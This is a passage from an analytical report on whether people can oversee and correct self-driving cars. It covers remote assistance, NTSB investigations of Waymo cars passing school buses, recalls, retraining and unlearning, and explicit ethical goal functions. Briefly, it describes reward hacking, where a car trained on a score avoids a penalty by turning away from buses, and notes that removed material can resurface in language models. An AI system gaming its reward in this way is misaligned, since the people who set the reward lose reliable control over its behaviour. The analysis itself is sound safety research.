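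Waymo's letter gives the most detailed description of the process. When a car meets something ambiguous, its software sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent may check whether the car is empty or clean, answer a question about the scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving or waiting. It compares the advice with what its sensors show at that moment and may use, delay or reject it. The agent then returns to a common pool to wait for a request from another car. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

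At Motional, the car also sends a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. For instance, if a crowded pick-up area blocks the car's lane, the agent might suggest two lane changes in a row instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. May Mobility's assistants can approve manoeuvres that the company has not authorised in advance. Remote staff at both companies therefore make decisions about driving, although they do not steer the cars.

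In remote driving, a person somewhere else steers, brakes and accelerates. Of the seven companies, only Tesla said its operators may do this on the road. In its letter, Tesla calls it a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position. The operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can drive no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

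The division of labour between the car and the remote assistant resembles the complementary work that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but the car's software determines when to request help. A remote assistant may prevent a mistake when the software is uncertain, but not when it is confident and wrong, because it then sends no request and no one at the company is watching. The value of remote assistance therefore depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty.

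Remote assistants also cannot help in an emergency, as Waymo acknowledges. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such case. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph past a line of stopped traffic near a school in Santa Monica when a nine-year-old girl ran out between two of the stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 mph, a car travels about 23 metres in the three seconds an assistant might take to answer.

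### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, eleven days before the one in Santa Monica. In Austin, a remote assistant had the time to respond that was lacking in Santa Monica.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms were out. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction in the left-hand lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

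The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the request was open, another car passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

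The remote assistant had real authority, since the car drove on after receiving the answer. The question was simple, the car was standing still, and no split-second reaction was needed, so conditions should have been close to ideal for human control. But the car, which had stopped as the law required, broke the law after the assistant intervened. It might eventually have driven on without an answer, because Waymo's cars often resolve their own requests, but on the known facts the assistant made the decision worse.

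The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent was working in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad does not explain this mistake. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

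The case also reveals a gap in the safeguard that all seven companies describe. They say that their cars will reject dangerous advice, which is plausible for a suggested path because the car can use its sensors to check whether, for example, a cyclist is in the way. But here the software requested a fact that it could not determine itself. A wrong answer removed the uncertainty that had kept the car stopped, and the car apparently had no independent way to check that answer.

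The wording of the question matters for the theory of tracking. Legislators made the rule to protect children who may cross the road, but the agent was asked only whether a signal was active, not whether it was safe or lawful to pass. The person did the work of a sensor, and the software turned the answer into a decision. A better prompt might require the agent to confirm that no children are boarding, or keep the car waiting until two people agree. Either would take longer, but the delay is acceptable when the car is already stopped at a school bus.

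One case isn't enough to estimate how often assistants are wrong. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars, and it isn't clear how many involved an assistant. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the federal regulator is examining whether a December 2025 recall fixed the underlying fault.

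### Staffing, location and delay

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driving licences and receive training in American road rules, while a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Markey's office found that no other company in the inquiry uses assistants abroad.

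The table draws on the companies' letters and their later answers to Markey's office. The delays are one-way transmission times and do not include the time a person needs to look and think.

| Company | Where the assistants work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median of 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
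| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Several centres in the United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |

Markey's office treats these differences as a serious safety concern and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It concedes that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice. A 250-millisecond delay matters a great deal to someone steering a car at 50 km/h, which travels about 3.5 metres in that time, but very little to someone telling a stopped car which way to go round a van. The total time from request to answer is more relevant, but Waymo gives it only as "a matter of seconds" and doesn't say how long the slowest answers take.

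Long waits are most likely when many cars need help at once. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. *School Bus Fleet* reports that hundreds stalled and that some blocked emergency vehicles. It is unclear how many were waiting for an assistant, but 70 assistants could not have answered 1,600 requests promptly. In Austin, a police officer who had never agreed to supervise a Waymo car had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move one that had stalled.

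All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Waymo argues that the number of requests does not matter, because the car usually finds the answer first. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but not to counting the answers that changed what a car did. Motional discloses only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that the car has learned to handle one type of problem, but not whether it needs less help overall.

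Outsiders cannot work out how often agents receive requests from the published staffing and mileage figures either. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, during which Waymo's cars drive about four million miles. If every answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer one request for every 2.8 miles driven. If they sat idle most of the time, there might be only one request in hundreds of miles.

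### When the remote person drives

Remote driving gives a person more direct control than advice does, but a few crashes have already happened during it. Tesla reported one to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, as a collision that happened while a remote operator was driving. According to Walford, a Model Y had stopped at the dead end of a residential street in Houston, and the operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. Walford counts two earlier incidents during remote interventions, in July 2025 and January 2026.

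The three incidents do not give a crash rate, because Tesla has not published how many times its operators have driven a car remotely. The low speed limit seems to have worked as intended in Houston, where a mistake at 10 mph or less was unlikely to hurt anyone badly. But the operator only had to move a stopped car out of a dead end, with no traffic to react to, and the car still hit something. Direct control by a remote operator does not guarantee better control, because a person who sees the road through cameras and a delayed connection may drive worse than the same person in the seat.

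### The data that would settle it

Whether assistants help overall depends on how often they correct the car and how often they mislead it. For each request that an assistant answers, let p be the chance that the car's own choice would have been wrong, c the chance that the assistant corrects a wrong choice, and s the chance that the assistant spoils a right one. Assistants reduce the number of wrong decisions only if

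p × c > (1 − p) × s

Suppose remote assistants correct 90% of a car's wrong choices and spoil 3% of its right ones. If the car would be wrong in 10% of cases, they prevent nine mistakes per hundred requests and cause about three. If the software improves until the car would be wrong in only 2%, they prevent about two and still cause about three, so they add more mistakes than they prevent even though they work as well as before. The comparison should also weight mistakes by the harm they could do, because passing a stopped school bus is much worse than waiting needlessly behind a van.

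To estimate these quantities, a company would have to record what the car proposed, what the assistant answered and what the car then did. It could estimate what the car would have done alone by replaying the scene in simulation without the assistant's answer, and it could have a second person judge the footage without knowing that answer. It would also need to count the times when the car should have requested help but did not, which a log of requests would not include.

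Researchers studying drivers need continuous recordings instead of clips around take-overs to find the mistakes nobody corrected and the interventions that made things worse. Following the same drivers through several software versions would show whether they catch a smaller share of mistakes as the car improves. These measurements would replace the invented percentages in the calculation above.

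Companies already have much of the information about assistants. Aurora records every session, May Mobility adds each suggestion to the car's log, and Waymo logs every interaction. Waymo also scores its agents on correctness and suspends their certification immediately when they make a mistake, so it must have some measure of how often they are wrong, but it has not published one.

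## Whether developers can correct a deployed driving system

When developers change the software, every car in the fleet behaves differently from then on, whereas a good answer from a remote assistant helps one car once. Gros and colleagues doubt that developers can correct cars this way if the cars rely on deep learning alone, because they think people cannot find the cause of an error, remove the example behind it or insert a missing value.

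A proper correction changes a car's behaviour wherever the reason for the correction applies, including in scenes nobody has recorded, and leaves the rest of its driving at least as good as before. Engineers could keep a car from passing stopped school buses by making it halt for everything yellow, but it would then halt needlessly for other yellow objects. Engineers call this kind of deterioration a regression.

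### Adding and removing training data

If a car sets off too early at school buses, the obvious remedy is to train it on more school buses. But a few thousand bus stops make little difference among millions of ordinary scenes, so developers can give them extra weight, w:

E(θ) = Σ over ordinary scenes (f(o; θ) − a)² + w × Σ over bus scenes (f(o; θ) − a)²

If w is small, the network can keep mishandling buses with almost no increase in its total error. If w is very large, training fits the buses more closely but makes the driving worse elsewhere, and the car may start stopping for empty parked buses or for anything with a flashing red light. Someone also has to check the new recordings for human drivers who pass stopped school buses.

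Removing the influence of bad training examples is harder. The strictest standard is that the resulting network should match one developers would have obtained without those examples. Retraining from scratch meets this standard, but it requires a full training run, and chance differences between runs can alter the car's behaviour in unrelated scenes. Developers can prepare for removals by dividing the recordings into, say, 20 portions, training a separate network on each and averaging the outputs. They then need to retrain only the networks trained on the bad examples. But each network learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a poor trade-off for driving, where rare scenes matter so much.

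Approximate methods adjust the finished network instead. For one recording z among n, a standard estimate of the parameters without it is

θ(without z) ≈ θ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the direction in which the error on z rises fastest, and H describes how the average error curves around the current parameters. The estimate works well for small, simple models. But it assumes that training settled at a single best solution, which is rarely true of a large network, and nobody can compute H exactly for billions of parameters. Other methods train the network to do badly on the unwanted examples, which can damage related skills. It is also hard to confirm that the examples' influence is gone. Researchers have found that a little further training can bring back material that an approximate method seemed to have removed from a language model.

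Gros and colleagues are right that bad examples are hard to remove from a finished network, although full retraining does remove them. Even after retraining, the bad behavior may persist, because the network can learn it from thousands of other recordings. For road safety, correcting the car's behavior usually matters more than removing every trace of a particular recording.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

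Training a large driving model from scratch is slow, so developers often fine-tune it instead, starting from the existing parameters and continuing training on a small, targeted set of examples. A typical risk of fine-tuning is forgetting, in which the model gets worse at tasks it had already learned. If the new set contains only school buses, training no longer penalises bad lane changes. Because the network uses many of the same parameters for both tasks, its lane changes can get worse while its behaviour at buses improves.

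Engineers can mix old recordings in with the new ones. They can also penalise changes to the parameters on which the older behaviour depends most:

E(new scenes) + λ × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on parameter i. A high λ protects that behaviour but makes it harder for the network to learn anything new. Engineers can also freeze the original network and train a small add-on, which they can remove if it causes problems. All these methods mainly protect the behaviour that the old recordings cover.

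Before a release, engineers can run the new version through a library of test scenes and compare its results with the old version's. But even if a car passes 10,000 test scenes without a failure, its true failure rate in scenes of that kind could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that meets 50,000 such scenes a day would average 15 failures a day. The tests also don't cover types of scene missing from the library.

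### Changing the score, adding a rule or limiting the roads

A reward or cost is the most direct place to insert a value, but the effect of changing it depends on when the software uses it. Some planners calculate a cost for each possible path while the car is driving, so an engineer can raise the cost of pulling away from a stopped school bus and see the effect in the next replay. If the software used the reward or cost only during training, changing it requires retraining.

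Raising the penalty for one mistake also reduces the relative weight of others. Motzkus and Bernhard's edited planner avoided more collisions but made less progress, and a car with a heavy school-bus penalty might wait indefinitely behind a bus whose driver forgot to switch off the lights. Training on a score can also produce unintended ways of earning it. For instance, the car might avoid the penalty by turning into a side street whenever a bus appears.

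Engineers can leave the network unchanged and check its output with a rule, such as one that blocks any path past a school bus with active signals. The rule takes effect without retraining, and an inspector can read it. However, it helps only if the perception software recognises the bus and its signals, and that software is usually learned. The rule may conflict with another, for example when the car must move for a fire engine. Frequent vetoes also leave the car in positions that were rare in training, such as halfway through a turn with no permitted path.

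Narrowing the operational design domain does not fix the fault in the network. It works only if the company can recognise the dangerous conditions in time, and it can move the risk elsewhere. For example, cars barred from freeways will make some of the same trips on streets with pedestrians and cyclists.

### How a new prediction method triggered an old priority

Waymo's school-bus recall is a useful test because the company gave both dates and a cause. It did so in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in for the regulator. Waymo's software already included features that keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", among them public buses and school buses. Waymo then released a new version on 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had the new version by mid-September.

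With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo has not published the calculation behind this decision, but a simplified planner can reproduce the mistake. Suppose the car sets off whenever

p × B > S

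where p is the estimated chance that it is blocking the bus, B is the cost of blocking it and S is the cost of leaving while the bus is loading. Let B be 10 and S be 4. If the prediction software puts p at 0.1, the left side is 1 and the car stays. If a new version puts p at 0.6, the left side is 6 and the car goes. Nobody has changed B or S, yet a priority that did no harm with the old predictions now makes the car break the law.

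Engineers could fix this planner by correcting p, by raising S, or by ignoring B whenever a school bus has its signals on. Waymo says it changed the software's priorities so that getting out of the way no longer ranks above staying stopped for the bus. It does not say whether it also changed the prediction method.

The first event Waymo attributes to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its other side, passing close to pupils getting off. Media reports of this incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

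That month, Waymo's engineers found the cause of a rise in the number of times its cars passed school buses. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo validated the fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last from 14 November, and reported no collisions.

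Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the installation. At NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles in that time. A correction that takes eight weeks comes much too late to help the children at a particular bus stop, but it is fast for a recall, since owners of ordinary cars often have to take them to a workshop.

The August release introduced a regression, and whatever tests Waymo ran beforehand did not prevent it. Waymo's own chronology supports Phil Koopman's point in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new in the autumn of 2025, the safe miles before then did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

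The case's implications for deep learning are less clear, because Waymo does not say in the filing which parts of the software were learned. The prediction method probably was, given how the company describes its system elsewhere. The priority for keeping out of the way could have been a hand-written rule, an adjustable weight or something a network learned in training. The repair could equally have been new code or new parameters.

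Engineers established that the software had classed the car as an obstruction, which they could hardly have worked out from a steering angle. This suggests that some readable output between the camera and the steering helped them. If so, the case is good evidence for the hybrid systems Gros and colleagues recommend, but provides little evidence about the pure end-to-end models they criticise.

### Incidents after the fix

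Waymo's software fix did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office dated 24 November, cites 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. Topka asked whether Waymo would comply with the district's request to stop operating while pupils were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it considered its recent software fixes sufficient. By late January 2026 the district had counted 23 incidents, and its spokesperson said the violations had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

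On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", a review of whether a remedy is adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's opening document (RQ26006). NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of which happened after 17 November 2025. It keeps the total confidential. The query will also examine what caused the later incidents. NHTSA has not yet found that the fix failed, but the query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall.

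A majority of incidents after the fix is consistent with anything from a large improvement to none at all. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and schools were then in session for roughly 36 weeks before NHTSA opened the query. Assuming the earlier incidents all fell within those nine weeks, four-fifths of the total would have come after the fix if the weekly number had stayed the same, and half if it had dropped by three quarters. Because Waymo's mileage was growing, any improvement per mile would be larger than the weekly improvement.

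Waymo's reply complicates this. The company told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March, which *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports. An incident leads to a citation only if somebody witnesses or films the car and then issues a ticket. But if the incidents did stop by the end of March, those after the November fix would all fall within about 15 school weeks. If they were a majority of all the incidents, the weekly number would have dropped by less than 40% in that period. The November fix would then have helped only moderately, and some later change would account for most of the reduction.

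The public counts are hard to reconcile because they measure different things. Austin's count of 19 violations comes from the district's November 2025 letter, although news reports still gave that number a year later. Waymo's count of 12 includes only the citations it attributes to the priority fault. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district.

The incidents also have different causes. Waymo attributes the 12 citations to its software. On 12 January 2026, the software stopped the car correctly, but a remote assistant's wrong answer then sent it past the bus. The NTSB also mentions an incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but has not published a cause. The Atlanta incident has no officially stated cause either, although its date and the car's behaviour fit the priority fault.

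For most of the later incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether the old fault remained, a different one appeared or an assistant made a mistake. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions. That would make sense if some cars had trouble recognising the signals, which a change of priorities cannot fix. William Riggs, a researcher who looked into the Austin cases, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that people were reporting similar situations as if they were identical. He may be right, but a family at the bus stop has little reason to care whether two violations have the same cause. A car that responds to the purpose of the law has to remain stopped in all of these situations.

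### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

In two later recalls, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive before it had a software remedy.

| Recall | Fault | First response | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, school buses | Cars set off again while the bus was still signalling | Software update from 5 November 2025 | Complete on 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026, flooded roads | Cars slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | Limits by weather and location on 20 April 2026 | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
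| 26E035, freeway construction zones | Cars entered closed zones and drove through at speed | Limits on freeway driving in April and again on 19 May 2026 | Installed from 16 to 29 June 2026 |

The flood recall began with a single event, recorded in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo restricted the fleet the same day through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, which it could do without knowing why the software had not stopped the car.

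Although the car had detected the water, a simple rule to stop for water would not solve the problem. A car that stops on a fast road for every large puddle will cause other crashes, and it is difficult to judge depth from the surface. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing one.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two sets of incidents that preceded the construction-zone recall. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The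 second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and this time it kept the restriction until it had new software. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, rank them above other hazards and slow down when they might be inside one. The company also arranged for remote assistants to do more if a car entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, just over five weeks after the restriction began.

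The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to the new recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 6 November Waymo installed another update, intended to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. The next day, according to Rivers, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly used the shoulder to do it.

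California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country. On 19 November the company filed a new recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

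Riggs had told KQED that Waymo can issue patches as the fleet learns, so that "it shouldn't repeat the same error twice". Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in spring and again in autumn, which is a clear counterexample if "error" means driving into a closed lane. If it means a particular software defect, the autumn incidents may not be a repeat, since Waymo has not explained how they relate to those in spring. The new recall also includes sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not. Outsiders cannot tell whether the June update made the mistake rarer without knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

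A restriction is a crude but dependable correction, because a car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo could similarly have protected school buses by keeping its cars off the road at school times, as districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked. Koopman suggests the less drastic options of putting safety drivers on board or using bus-tracking apps to route the cars around buses. Control through the operational design domain depends less on whether anyone can understand how the network works than on who has the authority to impose a limit. Waymo declined the request from the Austin district, which had no power to compel it, while a California regulator with that power ended driverless freeway trips.

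### Changing behaviour without being sure of the result

These cases count against the claim that people cannot correct cars containing deep-learning models. Waymo's engineers found a cause, changed a priority and updated thousands of cars within weeks. When they had no software fix, they could still prevent the dangerous situation.

The evidence suggests that developers can change what the cars do but often cannot tell how completely a change has worked. Waymo resumed freeway driving in June because it mistakenly thought it had dealt with the problem of construction zones. In December it considered its school-bus fix sufficient, and NHTSA is now investigating whether it was. Before the autumn incidents, Koopman had already counted two failed fixes for the buses and asked how anyone could trust the next announcement that a problem was solved.

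The recall filings do not establish whether deep learning caused Waymo's violations. Faults also return in hand-written software, where a change to one part can break another that worked. Koopman says he would expect end-to-end learning to have difficulty with rare situations that have their own rules. For example, a stop sign on the side of a bus means something different from one on a post. He does not claim that this difficulty caused the violations.

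The most useful missing number for the school buses is a rate per encounter:

v = illegal passes / encounters with a stopped, signalling school bus

Waymo could calculate how often each software version makes this mistake per encounter from its own logs, excluding encounters in which an assistant's answer decided the outcome. To show with 95% confidence that a new version makes the mistake less than once in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without it. Cameras on the buses provide an independent check on the violations. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses have such cameras, so the counts from other cities are probably too low.

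The same rate would help settle whether Waymo's cars or human drivers do better around school buses. Waymo maintains that its cars were better even before the fix, while Koopman's rough estimate is that they were perhaps ten times worse. He also cites a figure that only 2% of drivers caught by the Austin cameras reoffend. That comparison is unfair to Waymo if it treats the fleet as one driver, since thousands of cars meet far more buses than any person does. Counting violations per encounter for both groups would correct for this.

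Engineers could also replay recorded bus encounters on the software versions from before August, from September and from after the fix. Outsiders should choose some of the variations on these encounters, such as an unusual arrangement of lights, a bus on the far side of a junction or an ambulance behind the car. If Waymo chose all of them, the test would mainly cover causes the company already suspected. The replays should also include ordinary traffic, to reveal any regressions.

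Researchers would need a controlled comparison to find out whether learned systems are harder to correct. They could train an end-to-end model and build a modular system that drive about equally well, then give both the same fault, such as pulling away from a school bus too early when another vehicle approaches from behind. Separate teams would have the same time and computing power to repair them. Independent testers would then measure how often the fault remained in new scenes and what else had become worse. The results would support the argument of Gros and colleagues if the team with the end-to-end model repeatedly left more of the fault in place or caused more regressions.

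## Whether explicit rules and goals would restore control

Gros and colleagues propose a remedy that would spare developers much of this retraining. They would keep deep learning to recognise what is on the road, but leave the choice of action to an explicit model and a written goal function that people can read and edit.

### How a hybrid system would choose

Consider again the delivery van stopped half on the kerb. In the hybrid design, learned networks process the camera, radar and lidar data. They report a stationary van and an oncoming cyclist and predict where both will be in a few seconds. An explicit world model combines these reports with knowledge that people have written down, for example that a van in the lane blocks it and that a cyclist has no protection in a crash. The system uses this model to work out what each possible action would probably lead to. The goal function then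 scores the actions, and the car takes the one with the least expected harm. In simplified notation:

expected harm of action a = Σ P(outcome | a) × (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …)

The sum covers the possible outcomes. Each h measures one kind of harm, such as injury or fright, and each w sets how much that kind counts.

This design partly separates skill from values. Developers would be responsible for how well the car sees, predicts and plans, while regulators would oversee the goal function. A regulator could have a weight raised without any retraining, which would address the complaint that nobody can insert a missing value into a deep network. The separation is incomplete because the score depends on predicted probabilities as well as weights. In Waymo's school-bus fault, a new prediction method changed what the cars did although nobody had changed the priorities set for them.

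### Drawing the weights from the public

Someone has to decide which harms count and by how much. Gros and colleagues rely on Augmented Utilitarianism, which Aliman and Kester introduced in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019). Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its outcome alone, so its utility function needs only the resulting situation, s′. The augmented version, as *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) writes it, is

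Uₓ(s, a, s′)

The value now also depends on the situation beforehand, the action, and the person x from whose point of view it is judged. Two cars might each bruise a cyclist's arm, one while swerving to avoid a child and the other while trying to save ten seconds. An augmented function can score the two cases differently.

The framework relies on society to define what is good by supplying the attributes and weights. Gros and colleagues would start with a list of attributes from ethics and moral psychology. Members of the public would rank them in dangerous and everyday scenes and add any that were missing, and regulators would check the result against the law. The process would repeat as attitudes changed. Reed Mobility (2023), a transport consultancy, repeats a proposal to make such goal functions compulsory for self-driving vehicles.

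Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) made a first attempt at an ethical goal function in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students. Participants read pairs of outcomes and chose the better one, or neither. The outcomes differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's own responsibility, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action and environmental damage. The function works in two stages. If one option involves at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or death, it selects the milder one. Otherwise, it adds up the weights of all six attributes. It predicted 63.8% of the choices. Participants strongly preferred choosing an outcome to choosing neither, so picking one of the two outcomes at random would have been right roughly half the time.

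A worse problem is that, other things being equal, the function scores a car that obeys the law and kills someone higher than one that briefly enters a bus lane and seriously injures them. Among the severe outcomes, a serious injury counts as +0.455 and a death as −0.697, a difference of about 1.15, while any breach of traffic law by the car lowers the score by at least 1.24. The students probably did not intend this ranking. The model estimated 23 parameters from only 12 different severe scenarios, so the weights may partly reflect which combinations happened to come up.

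This example partly supports explicit goals, because anyone with the published weights can find the fault by adding them up. A similar preference in an end-to-end network might go unnoticed until a crash. But someone has to look for such faults, and a regulator who checked only whether the attributes were lawful would have missed this one.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask, so whoever designs the survey has some influence over how the car behaves. Gros (2025) found that people gave more utilitarian answers after seeing 3D animations than 2D drawings. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) adds that moral priorities vary by situation.

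### Scoring paths by the reasons of the people affected

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, start from the people affected rather than from kinds of harm. Their method takes several candidate paths from a planner and scores each path T:

S(T) = B(w) × Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(T)

Fᵢ(T) is person i's score, between 0 and 1, averaged over the path's duration. The policymaker, the driver and the cyclist are scored as in the group's replanning simulation. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and B penalises uneven weights.

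The table applies the method to the car behind the cyclist. The scores for each person are invented, but they follow the pattern of the published simulation. The last three columns give the weighted sum before it is multiplied by B. Where one person has a weight of 0.6, the other two have 0.2 each.

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Policymaker at 0.6 | Cyclist at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
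| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Pass close | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Pass wide | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

With equal weights, the car passes close to the cyclist. If the policymaker's weight rises to 0.6, the car stays behind. If the cyclist's weight rises to 0.6 instead, the car passes wide, because that option scores 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78. Raising the cyclist's weight from a third to just over 0.4 is enough to switch the car from the close pass to the wide one.

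Suryana and colleagues added the factor B to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 for equal weights and, by the printed formula, about 0.4 for either uneven set in the table. But B multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it doesn't change which path scores best. If anyone's weight is zero, every path scores zero and the method can't choose between them. A designer can use B to notice that someone has been left out, but B doesn't change the chosen path when a cyclist's weight is merely too low.

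In the simulation, too, the closest of three passes scored highest under equal weights and staying behind scored lowest, even though most of the experts in the Delft interviews put the cyclist first. The averaging helps to explain this. If a near miss reduces the cyclist's score to zero for one second of a 20-second path, her average falls by only 0.05. The part of her score that depends on distance also falls little when a car passes close to her. If distances are in metres and she wants 1.5 metres of room, a car that leaves no gap still gives her a distance score of e^(−0.3), or 0.74, at that moment.

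These faults can be fixed. Suryana's thesis allows for other ways of combining the moments of a path. Designers could score each path by the cyclist's worst moment instead of her average and discard any path that scores below a fixed minimum, so that the driver's convenience could not outweigh a near miss.

The method needs no access to the planner's internals, so it can be used with an end-to-end model that offers several paths. Suryana suggests that regulators could apply it when approving a vehicle, and could also work backwards from a chosen path to the weights that would explain it. But a single choice only narrows the weights to a range. In the table, for example, the close pass wins under many sets of weights.

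### Thirteen kinds of reasons

Considering only three people, with one reason each, leaves out much of what matters in traffic. Before showing their 18 experts the cyclist scene, Suryana and colleagues asked them what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects matter and how these might affect the plan. Twelve of the experts worked in academia and six in industry, in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. Their fields ranged from motion planning to law and traffic psychology. The researchers coded the answers independently, then discussed and resolved their disagreements.

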